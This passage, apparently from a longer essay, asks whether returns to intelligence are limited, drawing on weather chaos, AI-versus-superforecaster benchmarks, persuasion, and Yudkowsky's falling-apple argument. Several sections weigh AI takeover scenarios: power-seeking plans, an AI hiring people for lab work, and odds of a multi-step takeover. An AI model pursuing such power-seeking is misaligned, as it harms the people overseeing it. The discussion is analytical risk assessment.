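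The limit on prediction has to be measured separately in each field. Sotala notes that it also depends on the available tools, since weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork and intuition before modern meteorology. Weather is now the best field for measuring the limit, because forecasters can check their predictions every day and AI has recently overtaken the best conventional methods.

### The two-week limit

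According to the American Economic Association's summary, five-day weather forecasts were as accurate by 2021 as one-day forecasts were in 1980, a gain of about one day per decade. Heninger and Johnson guess that the progress looks linear because computing power has grown exponentially while the problem has become exponentially harder. The logarithm in the horizon formula would produce this pattern.

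Meteorologists have long believed that day-by-day forecasts can't be useful beyond about two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model doubled every five days and extrapolated from that rate. In 1969 Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit.

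Lorenz's argument concerns systems with many scales of motion, from gusts to continent-sized weather patterns. Errors at small scales grow faster than errors at large ones, and then spread to larger scales. Suppose, as an invented example, that an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather systems to the largest ones, two and a half days to reach the medium-sized ones from the scale below, and half as long for each smaller scale. However small the original error, it reaches the largest systems in less than ten days. On the pinball table, every thousandfold improvement in measurement extends the prediction horizon by the same 4.3 collisions, so the horizon has no upper limit until measurement fails. In Lorenz's system each improvement adds less than the one before, and the horizon is finite even if the instruments miss only an infinitesimal detail.

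Later work has changed the estimated limit only a little. Studies that Vonich and Hakim cite put it at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 days in the tropics. These studies compare two nearly identical runs of the same model, so they assume the model is perfect.

### What AI has gained

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, report that AI weather models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using orders of magnitude less computing power. The AI models learn from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather and then predict in steps, often of 6 to 24 hours. Researchers usually consider a forecast useful as long as the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal weather stays above 0.6. An AI model from Hassanzadeh and colleagues met this standard for 9.1 days, and Pangu-Weather,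 a well-known AI model, met it for 9.3.

This gain came from better models, which extracted more from existing records without new satellites or instruments. Human-designed methods had therefore missed some useful information in them. But forecasts still stop being useful well before the two-week limit. AI models also fail on extreme events unlike any in their training records, which is relevant to whether an AI could plan its way through an unprecedented situation.

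Better data would help too. Vonich and Hakim cite an estimate that cutting the errors in today's starting measurements by a factor of ten would extend forecasting skill in the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Intelligence can help design instruments or choose where to place them, but somebody still has to build them.

Cheaper computation lets forecasters run a model many times from slightly different starting points and average the results. This cancels some of the random error but doesn't directly extend the horizon. Such averages can keep some skill for up to about 23 days, although they lose detail about particular days. Lower costs also bring forecasts to people who couldn't previously afford them. That may be worth more than an extra day of foresight, but it comes from plentiful computation rather than better thinking.

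The success of these models is a reason to be careful about calling a task impossible. Lorenz was among those who doubted that forecasts learned from past weather could work, and one estimate held that they would need 10³⁰ years of records, but forty years turned out to be enough. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today, whereas neural networks learn a general rule and can apply what happened in one region to another. The two-week limit is a different kind of claim because it concerns the atmosphere itself rather than one method of forecasting.

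Hassanzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models are accurate because their training records leave out most of the small, fast motions through which errors grow. They tested this on a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced snapshots of the slow variables forecast them well. Networks with the same design trained on every variable at every time step behaved more like the simplified atmosphere, including its explosive growth of tiny errors, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

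Pangu-Weather showed a similar pattern. Its versions step forward by different amounts, and forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days with 24-hour steps but only 2.0 days with one-hour steps. The one-hour version must run 24 times as often, and each run adds some error, so leaving out detail may not explain the whole difference. Still, the two experiments suggest that an agent can forecast a chaotic system better by ignoring much of it. The pinball calculation leaves out this kind of skill, because it assumes that the only way to predict further ahead is to measure more finely.

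### Can anyone stretch the limit?

Vonich and Hakim claim that the atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days. They ran GraphCast, another AI model, from 732 starting times in 2020. For each one, they compared the forecast with the actual weather and calculated how to change the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times, gradually including later days. The resulting changes were about as large as typical errors in weather measurements.

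Forecasts from these adjusted starting conditions had 86% less error at ten days than ordinary ones, and all 732 improved by at least 77%. In a subset of 61 that the researchers optimised over 32 days, useful skill lasted 27.5 days, and some statistically detectable skill remained at 33 days.

These are forecasts of the past, made with knowledge of the outcome. Vonich and Hakim show that such starting conditions exist, at least for GraphCast, but say they have no way to find them in time for a real forecast. When they applied only the average correction to every starting time, which is closer to what a real forecaster could do, the error over 30 days fell by just 1–2%.

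To test whether the corrections fix errors in the measurements or errors in GraphCast, Vonich and Hakim gave the corrected starting conditions to Pangu-Weather. Its error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Pangu-Weather couldn't use all the adjusted information, but much of the improvement was probably specific to GraphCast.

Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns, in which case Lorenz's limit would be too strict. Work by Hassanzadeh and colleagues gives a reason to doubt this. If AI models lack rapid small-scale error growth because their training data omits it, then a long forecast horizon in such a model may be weak evidence about the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim can reply that their forecasts matched the real weather of 2020, not just another run of the model.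 That is a fair point, but it would be much stronger if they hadn't used the same weather to choose the starting conditions. Neither paper reports a real forecast that stayed useful for four weeks, which would come much closer to settling the matter.

How much more accurate the starting data must be to extend a forecast depends on who is right. In the optimised forecasts, errors doubled every 5.8 days. If that were the atmosphere's own rate, which Vonich and Hakim caution it isn't, forecasting two more weeks ahead would require starting data about five times more accurate. When they compared slightly different runs of GraphCast, the errors doubled roughly every day, and at that rate two more weeks would require data about 16,000 times more accurate. If Lorenz was right, no improvement in the data would be enough.

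## Predicting human affairs: the argument from irreducible uncertainty

No equation describes how errors grow in an election campaign or a war, so nobody can calculate a prediction horizon for human affairs as Heninger did for pinball. Anyone who thinks people already forecast such events about as well as possible has to argue from forecasters' track records. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than people at forecasting such events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

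### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think that debates about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, rather than on intelligence. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who are using AI.

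They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but give two reasons why this need not lead to a loss of control. The first is that human limitations matter little in most real tasks. Machines easily beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation. When a real job needs superhuman speed, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. They think irreducible error leaves AI little room to do better than people in many other tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. The second is that people can stop a capable system from gaining power by auditing it, monitoring it and restricting its access.

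Only the first reason is a form of the limited-returns claim. It counts as an explicit statement of that claim under the rules used to grade forecasters' rationales, and none of the published rationales contained one. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't count as low estimators, because they refuse to give a probability of catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no foundation. An insurer can price car accidents from records of similar accidents, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there is no record of similar events or precise model for AI catastrophe. They also call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before better measurements settled whether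 it would. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a different kind of risk, although forecasters disagree widely about that too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasts of a nuclear war before 2050 are below 16% and a quarter are above 40%.

Whether or not that distinction holds, refusing to give an estimate fits the rest of their view better than giving a low one. If nobody can foresee the course of human affairs, it is hard to see what justifies an estimate of 0.1% rather than 10%. Someone with a low estimate might answer that a takeover requires long plans, which would fail in an unpredictable world, but unpredictability would also ruin the plans of the people trying to prevent a takeover.

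Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified other parts of the essay without changing its forecasting prediction. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that powerful technologies often have social effects nobody foresaw. In May 2026, they added that their optimism about misuse depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers and on how well society prepares. It doesn't depend on slow adoption, because attackers needn't wait for organisations to change.

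### Why the limit should be at the human level

The AI Futures Project is the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI quickly becomes far more capable than people. In a reply written with the blogger Scott Alexander, the group agrees that some error is irreducible but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". It also denies that there is a single human level, because the best forecaster in a village of 100 will usually lose to the best in a city of a million. Around 1980 the best available forecasters were probably professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified superforecasters, who did better, and teams of them with statistical tools did better still. At each stage someone could have claimed that the best forecasters of the time had reached the limit.

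Some of those gains were large. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). This history is a good reason to distrust anyone who says forecasting has now reached its limit, but it doesn't show that the next gain will be as large as the last. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example, since it is more likely to be near its maximum than, for instance, energy generation.

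### How a forecast's error divides

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%:

- If the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't happen, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

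Always saying 50% earns 0.25, and perfect foresight earns 0. Now suppose that someone who used all the available information perfectly would give the event a probability of q, and that the forecaster says p. The forecaster's expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The first term is irreducible, but more skill can remove the second, which comes from the forecaster's own mistakes. If q is 70%, even a perfect reasoner averages 0.21. A ten-point mistake, such as saying 60%, raises the average only to 0.22, so a good forecaster can look almost as accurate as a perfect one.

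The irreducible part of forecasting error depends on what information is available. If someone finds a fact that splits a set of 70% questions into two equal groups, one at 90% and one at 50%, the best possible average Brier score falls from 0.21 to 0.17. The claim that people are near the limit therefore implies both that they use their information almost perfectly and that there is little more worth finding out. An AI could disprove the second part by reading far more than any person, even if it reasoned no better.

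Nobody observes q, so researchers can't tell from a score how much of it is irreducible. They can only check whether scores stop improving as forecasters become more capable.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute built ForecastBench to make this comparison. Every two weeks, AI systems receive 500 new questions. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public statistics; for example, whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh will still hold a particular world record in a month. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms; for example, whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date.

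Forecasting tests must use questions about future events, because tests on past events are easy to contaminate. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, casts doubt on several earlier claims that AI had matched people. In one test on 177 old questions, a language model scored 0.0934 and a human crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. But the model was ahead only after a statistical correction that wasn't applied to the crowd's forecasts, and some web pages it retrieved may have been misdated and revealed answers.

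Superforecasters took part in ForecastBench only once, in July 2024. Later AI systems answer different questions, so the Institute adjusts every score for difficulty. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported these results:

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, released March 2023 | 0.131 |
| GPT-4.5, released February 2025 | 0.101 |
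| Median superforecaster forecast | 0.081 |

A perfect reasoner would average about 0.081 if every question had an answer that was 91% likely. So the superforecasters' score is compatible with their being at the limit already or still being far from it.

Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.016 a year and would draw level in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. They also found that, on market questions, GPT-4.5 relied heavily on the current market prices, which the models could see. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave exactly the market price. Models without access to the prices started further behind but improved faster on these questions, by 0.036 a year.

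In spring 2026, superforecasters were still well ahead on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. By July the gap had closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though by a narrower margin. Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

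The superforecasters still had the best overall score that month, 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod's own model was then in fourth place, with 67.7. These scores use a newer scale on which, according to Epoch AI, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. AI had caught up with the superforecasters but had not clearly passed them.

### What the expert panel expected

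The result came sooner than most forecasters had thought likely. The Institute asked in Wave 5 of its expert panel, published in February 2026, when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that this left out what the superforecasters thought the milestone would mean. In their rationales, superforecasters argued that access to data matters more than judgement on many of the questions, and that the humans' score came from a single exercise in 2024. One respondent noted that if enough AI systems take the test every two weeks, one of them will eventually beat the humans by luck. Another thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard". Good Judgment is right that forecasting an early date doesn't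 imply admiration for AI. But its complaint is a little unfair, because the preceding sentence in the blog post said that forecasters debated the achievement's significance.

The rationales are better evidence about belief in limited returns than the dates are. Some superforecasters describe a weakness of AI: they expect it to do well where data is plentiful and badly where data is sparse and context matters. Narayanan and Kapoor claim instead that the events themselves are too uncertain for any forecaster to predict.

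### Is the comparison fair?

After the July announcement, Good Judgment renewed its criticism in *Not So Fast*. It said the superforecasters of 2024 had worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas research suggests teams consistently do better than individuals. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, were really dataset questions, and that the Institute hadn't shown whether the best systems were still relying on market prices.

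An anonymous analysis from August 2026, *The copier line*, tested that last suspicion on 423,396 resolved market forecasts. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than they would have by repeating the price they were shown. None did significantly better after the analysis corrected for the number of tests, and only Cassi's system and the superforecasters did before that correction. Cassi's system is therefore probably doing more than copying, but the prices are typically about ten days old when systems submit their forecasts, so some of its advantage may come from more recent news.

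Metaculus better answers the complaint about an outdated human baseline, because its professional forecasters compete against AI on the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of AI systems against these professionals. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the humans won.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
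|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The humans' lead in the last season is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals still beat every AI system. Good Judgment had cited Metaculus as a contest the professionals won "by a large margin", which was true in 2025 but no longer is.

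In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to anyone, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, as the Hindustan Times points out, and the questions covered only about four months. Still, this contest, the professionals' results and ForecastBench all suggest that AI is now about as good as the best people on ordinary short-term questions. In 2025 the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best humans. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), after starting to work with an AI forecasting company.

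### How much room is left

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that AI wouldn't meaningfully exceed the human level, so reaching that level doesn't contradict them. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, says their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have been falsified or soon will be, but the evidence on forecasting so far shows AI only matching humans.

Daniel Reeves gives a reason to expect forecasting scores to level off soon. In a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, he and his colleagues found that prediction markets had only 3–6% less error than simple statistical models, perhaps because the simple models had already captured nearly everything that anyone could know in advance.

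Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that sport is a special case, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep matches uncertain. In the sports data, markets beat a constant guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13. This is a good reason not to apply the sports result directly to politics, but it doesn't show that political forecasts can get much better, since the professionals may have already made most of the possible improvement.

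Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses a rough scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters 35 and a perfect forecaster 100. If AI improves on the best humans by as much as markets improved on simple models, it would level off at 56. A gain as large as the best forecasting team's over earlier superforecasters would take it to 65, and one as large as chess computers' over human champions would take it to 85. If a market gave a 50% chance to something that will happen, these three AIs would give it 54%, 56% and 62% on average. Alexander admits that this is a very rough calculation, but it helps to clarify the disagreement by showing that even someone who expects considerable progress does not expect near-perfect forecasts.

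### The forecasts that planning requires

An agent that wants power needs to predict what would happen if it acted in one way rather than another. This is harder than predicting what will happen, which is what most tests measure, and AI may be worse at it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts, such as "if this party wins, how likely is a stock market crash?" The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Researchers at the institute think AI is improving gradually but is still behind the best superforecasters.

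An accurate conditional forecast can also mislead a planner. A party may win because the economy is already bad, in which case its victory predicts a bad economy without causing one. The Institute is studying this with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect. They can't do that with real history, which limits how much anyone, however intelligent, can learn about the effects of a particular action. Low estimators could build a stronger argument on this limit than on election forecasts.

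Political forecasts also need more testing. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares predictions from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, with forecasts from Metaculus and, for six events, from experts. As the events resolve, the results will show how well AI handles the kind of question superforecasters expect it to struggle with. The comparison with experts will be imperfect because Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, while the experts could answer until 27 July and so had up to almost six more weeks of news to use.

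### Persuasion

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor limit it to persuading people to act against their own interests. They criticise *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a study in which language models tried to persuade volunteers. In some of its tests, the volunteers only had to say whether they believed a claim, and they lost nothing by answering. In others, they could donate a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without any pressure. Neither result would show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* acknowledges this limitation.

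A fair test would have AI systems and skilled human persuaders talk to similar people who had something substantial to lose, but an ethics committee would probably refuse the versions that mattered most. The AI Futures Project argues that someone who had only seen their own village couldn't have predicted a person as charismatic as Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan. This example shows how widely people vary, but both men fall within the human range, so it is only indirect evidence about charisma beyond that range.

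The prediction is also less reassuring than it sounds because it covers only persuading people to act against their own interest. In Soares's story about protein machines, the AI hires people over the internet to do laboratory work. They earn a wage and, as far as they know, are acting in their own interest. An AI that pays well, gives good advice and makes its owners rich could gain a great deal of influence without persuading anyone to make a sacrifice.

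### What would settle the forecasting question

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander calls forecasting a great test case. He says he has thought about Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction longer than any of their others and has not found a decisive refutation. If AI forecasting levels off near the best humans, he would take more seriously the idea that persuasion and research have similar limits. If its scores keep improving, he would expect the same in other skills. He thinks the answer will be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

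It may take longer than that, because Narayanan and Kapoor don't say how large a lead would be "meaningful" or how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration. A narrow victory for AI therefore wouldn't refute them. The strongest evidence for their claim would be AI scores that stayed just ahead of live teams of superforecasters for several years while the same systems kept improving at mathematics and programming. Evidence against it would be a lead that kept growing on both political and financial questions, say until AI's error was a third lower than those teams'.

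However, AI systems' forecasts might also level off because the systems have exhausted their information, which is mostly the same news that people read. In that case, new data would help. Mantic seems to believe this, since it gives its system paid specialist datasets.

Even a small advantage can matter if an agent uses it often enough. An agent that wins 55% of independent, even-money bets of equal size has about an 82% chance of being ahead after 100 bets, and is almost certain to be ahead after 1,000. AI forecasts are cheap enough to make in such numbers. One from FutureSearch takes about ten minutes and costs a few dollars, whereas human superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000.

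Real opportunities run out, though. One of Preseen's developers used AI to turn $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. When Alexander asked whether another seven months would bring the same rate of return, the developer said no, because the AI had already taken the easy profits and similar systems were now competing for the rest.

A small advantage in prediction also helps little when a plan fails at the first mistake. If a takeover required ten correct even-odds judgements in a row, an agent that was right 55% of the time would succeed in about 0.25% of attempts, compared with about 0.1% for one that guessed.

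## Learning from few observations: the argument from scarce data

The scarce-data argument for limited returns to intelligence is that an AI, like a forecaster, can run out of useful information, whatever it is trying to learn. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, makes the boldest claim against this. In *That Alien Message* (2008), he writes that a superintelligence connected to a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the time it had seen three frames of video of a falling apple.

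### Two minutes of new data

The remark is the moral of a short story. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars start to brighten and dim, one each second. After about seven weeks they have transmitted a grid of 4,194,304 binary digits. They then stop for ten years, while physicists and codebreakers work out what kind of world the grid might depict. As more grids arrive, they infer the physics of a place with five dimensions. The senders turn out to be rather stupid aliens, so slow that the whole story takes three days for them, and their computers are probably running our universe as a simulation. Humanity learns enough of their biochemistry to trick one of them into mixing the contents of some vials, which produces tiny machines under human control.

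Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a reasoner can learn from finite data. One more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the probability a reasoner gives to the remaining hypotheses. But four million bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from an astronomical number, and he thinks even Einstein used data far less efficiently than that. He objects when people hear that a limit exists and assume that humans are already close to it. The AI Futures Project makes the same objection about forecasting, and it is a fair one.

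However, the ideal reasoner in this comparison has infinite computing power. It simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for the ones where stars flicker in the right order. No machine could do that, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap between Einstein and the ideal a real AI could close.

The story also contains some evidence for the other side. A civilisation of brilliant people spends ten years on the first grid and still has two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second grid, which take about two minutes to arrive, fit one theory and look nothing like what the other predicted. The humans' final victory also depends on the aliens' physics papers and laboratories.

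### What the apple doesn't show

In 2023 the blogger titotal, a computational physicist who found the mistake in the LEAP survey, wrote a long rebuttal of the sentence about the apple. titotal agrees that an AI would learn a great deal from the first few frames. From two frames in which the apple has turned slightly, it could work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and a third could reveal acceleration. After that the returns fall quickly, because frame 2,001 is easy to predict from the first 2,000.

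The frames would even count against the right theory. Under Newton's law all masses attract each other, yet two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. The attraction between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each of them just over a nanometre in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. (The acceleration in titotal's essay is more than ten times too small, but correcting it doesn't affect the argument.) Henry Cavendish had to design an experiment to measure such a force, using a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

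Many other theories fit the apple's fall equally well. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might exert a constant force on everything above it. To prefer Newton's theory, the AI would have to suppose that something about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple lies out of view, and that its pull follows an inverse-square law. An inverse-square force grows by less than one part in a million while an apple falls two metres, so a webcam couldn't distinguish it from a force that doesn't depend on distance.

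Bayes' theorem shows why a cleverer reader can't fix this. For two theories A and B and some data D,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)}=\frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If both theories predict the data equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the odds between them don't change. In Solomonoff induction, the formal ideal that Yudkowsky appeals to, the starting odds depend on simplicity: each extra bit in the shortest program for a theory halves its starting probability. If general relativity took 100 bits more than Newton's theory, it would start with odds of about one in 10³⁰ and keep them until there was an observation that the two theories predicted differently. A video contains millions of bits, but only the bits that the theories predict differently can change the odds.

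Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) describes two observations that did help. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and starlight passing the Sun bends twice as much as that theory predicts. Detecting the first required precise astronomical records, and detecting the second required an expedition to observe the 1919 solar eclipse.

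titotal ends with a trick. The essay invites readers to study a picture of an apple and one of some grass for signs of relativity, then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software that made them contains neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. Pictures like these can look the same whether or not relativity is true, so nobody could deduce it from them.

Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a real photograph contains much more than the motion of an apple. Shadows and the scattering of light in the apple's skin might lead an AI to the laws of electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. titotal doubts this, because an AI that doesn't know what temperature is would find even a full spectrum of the light hard to interpret.

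The two also disagree less than it seems. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would be considering general relativity, perhaps as a less likely hypothesis than Newton's theory. He may well be right, since a sufficiently inventive mind could write down many possible laws. But having the right law among many candidates would give the AI little power, because building something that works usually depends on knowing which candidate is true.

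### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein's route to general relativity gives each side some support. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, points out that Einstein had little observational reason to seek a new theory of gravity when he began work on one in 1907. Newton's laws were extremely accurate, and astronomers blamed the anomaly in Mercury's orbit on an undiscovered planet. Einstein started from the thought that acceleration mimics gravity. In the spaceship example, titotal gives this same ambiguity as a reason why the AI would be stuck, but it was Einstein's main clue.

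Einstein's discovery of general relativity favours Yudkowsky, since it shows that a thinker can find the right theory before the evidence makes it necessary. But Einstein had far more to work with than observations of a falling apple. He had Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, the failure of experiments to detect the Earth's motion through space, and measurements showing to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. Even so, his 1913 draft of the theory contained the wrong equations, and he took two more years to correct them.

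Zahavy concludes that language models can't make this kind of leap. A system that learns by reducing its errors would find almost no errors in Newton's theory, and might explain Mercury's orbit with a hidden planet, as the astronomers did. *Ništa od umjetnog Einsteina*, by Berecki, reports that researchers have tried and failed to get an AI limited to early-twentieth-century knowledge to rediscover relativity and quantum physics. These may be real weaknesses of current AI, but they can't show that intelligence in general has such a limit, because a human brain made the leap.

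### Choosing the next observation

titotal acknowledges that a real AI wouldn't be confined to a few frames of video, and expects that an AI with the same experimental results as people would work out the laws of physics much faster than they did. A real AI could also choose what to observe next, and intelligence may be especially useful for that.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely theories, exactly one of which is right. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A scientist who could always find a yes-or-no experiment that split the remaining theories in half would need only about ten. That is a fiftyfold gain from thinking alone, but no further increase in intelligence could bring the average much below ten without an instrument that gives more than a yes-or-no answer.

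In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), Rowstron and Chadha tested AI systems on this skill for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. They built five virtual worlds, one each for chemistry, physics, ecology, genetics and causal inference. Each world had about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. An AI had up to 24 hours to work out the rules by running experiments with simulated instruments. The researchers counted the best of three attempts. GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither found more than three of the five in physics, ecology or genetics, although scores had risen sharply in six months.

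In a second test, the AI systems looked for the best mixture of 40 ingredients and lost points for running too many experiments. When allowed to write their own code, GPT-5.4 ran about 35 experiments on average and Gemini 3.1 ran about 159, though Gemini found better materials. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, and neither test measures delay, because a simulated experiment takes almost no time. But the first test is good evidence that AI can discover laws that were not in its training data, and the second suggests that the amount of data an AI needs depends heavily on how it searches.

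### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has listed the limits on intelligence more carefully than most sceptics. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which proposed the phrase "marginal returns to intelligence", lists five factors that limit what intelligence can do. He finds it implausible that superior intelligence would transform the world within days, and equally implausible that it would add very little.

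| Factor | Amodei's example | Part of the limited-returns claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time, and many must follow one another | Yes, as slow data |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them | Yes |
| Intrinsic complexity | A very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only marginally further ahead | Yes |
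| Constraints from humans | Laws, clinical trials and people's habits | No |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | No |

Under the grading rules for the forecasters' rationales, this is a partial statement of the claim. Amodei accepts every point in it but rejects the general conclusion.

He rejects the conclusion because he thinks intelligence gradually "routes around" many of these limits. Clever researchers could build a bigger particle accelerator, or find a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He estimates that major discoveries, such as gene editing or a new kind of microscope, come about once a year and drive more than half of all progress in biology. With many more talented researchers, he thinks, they could come at least ten times as often.

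Amodei's best example is CRISPR, the gene-editing technique. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind it since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If many discoveries are like this, much of the apparent shortage of data is a shortage of insight. But Amodei chose the example with hindsight. We know CRISPR was a good idea because it worked, and we don't count the equally promising ideas that only an experiment could rule out.

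Amodei, like Carlsmith, accepts these limits but doesn't give a low estimate. At an Axios event in September 2025, he put the chance that AI goes very badly at 25%. That outcome is vaguer than the tournament's catastrophe and has no deadline, but the figure is far above 1%. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeats his earlier definition of powerful AI, the system whose limits he listed, and writes that AI of this level raises "civilizational concerns" for him. But two people can't show that the beliefs are uncorrelated, and someone who thought the limits were permanent might be less worried.

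One of the five limits may also not apply to a hostile AI. Amodei expects an aligned AI to obey the law and avoid harming people, and notes that an unaligned one might not. Drug developers spend years showing that a treatment is safe, which an attacker would have no reason to do. The attacker would still have to find out whether a weapon worked, and team 343 raised this difficulty with laboratory experiments in 2022.

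### When a computer can check the answer

If scarce data is a serious obstacle, AI should advance fastest where it needs no new data. The results of 2026 fit that prediction. Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof follows from axioms and a program called Lean can check every step.

In 1991 Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which says that waves can't stay extremely focused for long. Mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions by 2019. An OpenAI model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October 2026, and a Lean version followed the next day, according to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture in all dimensions, as The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* reports.

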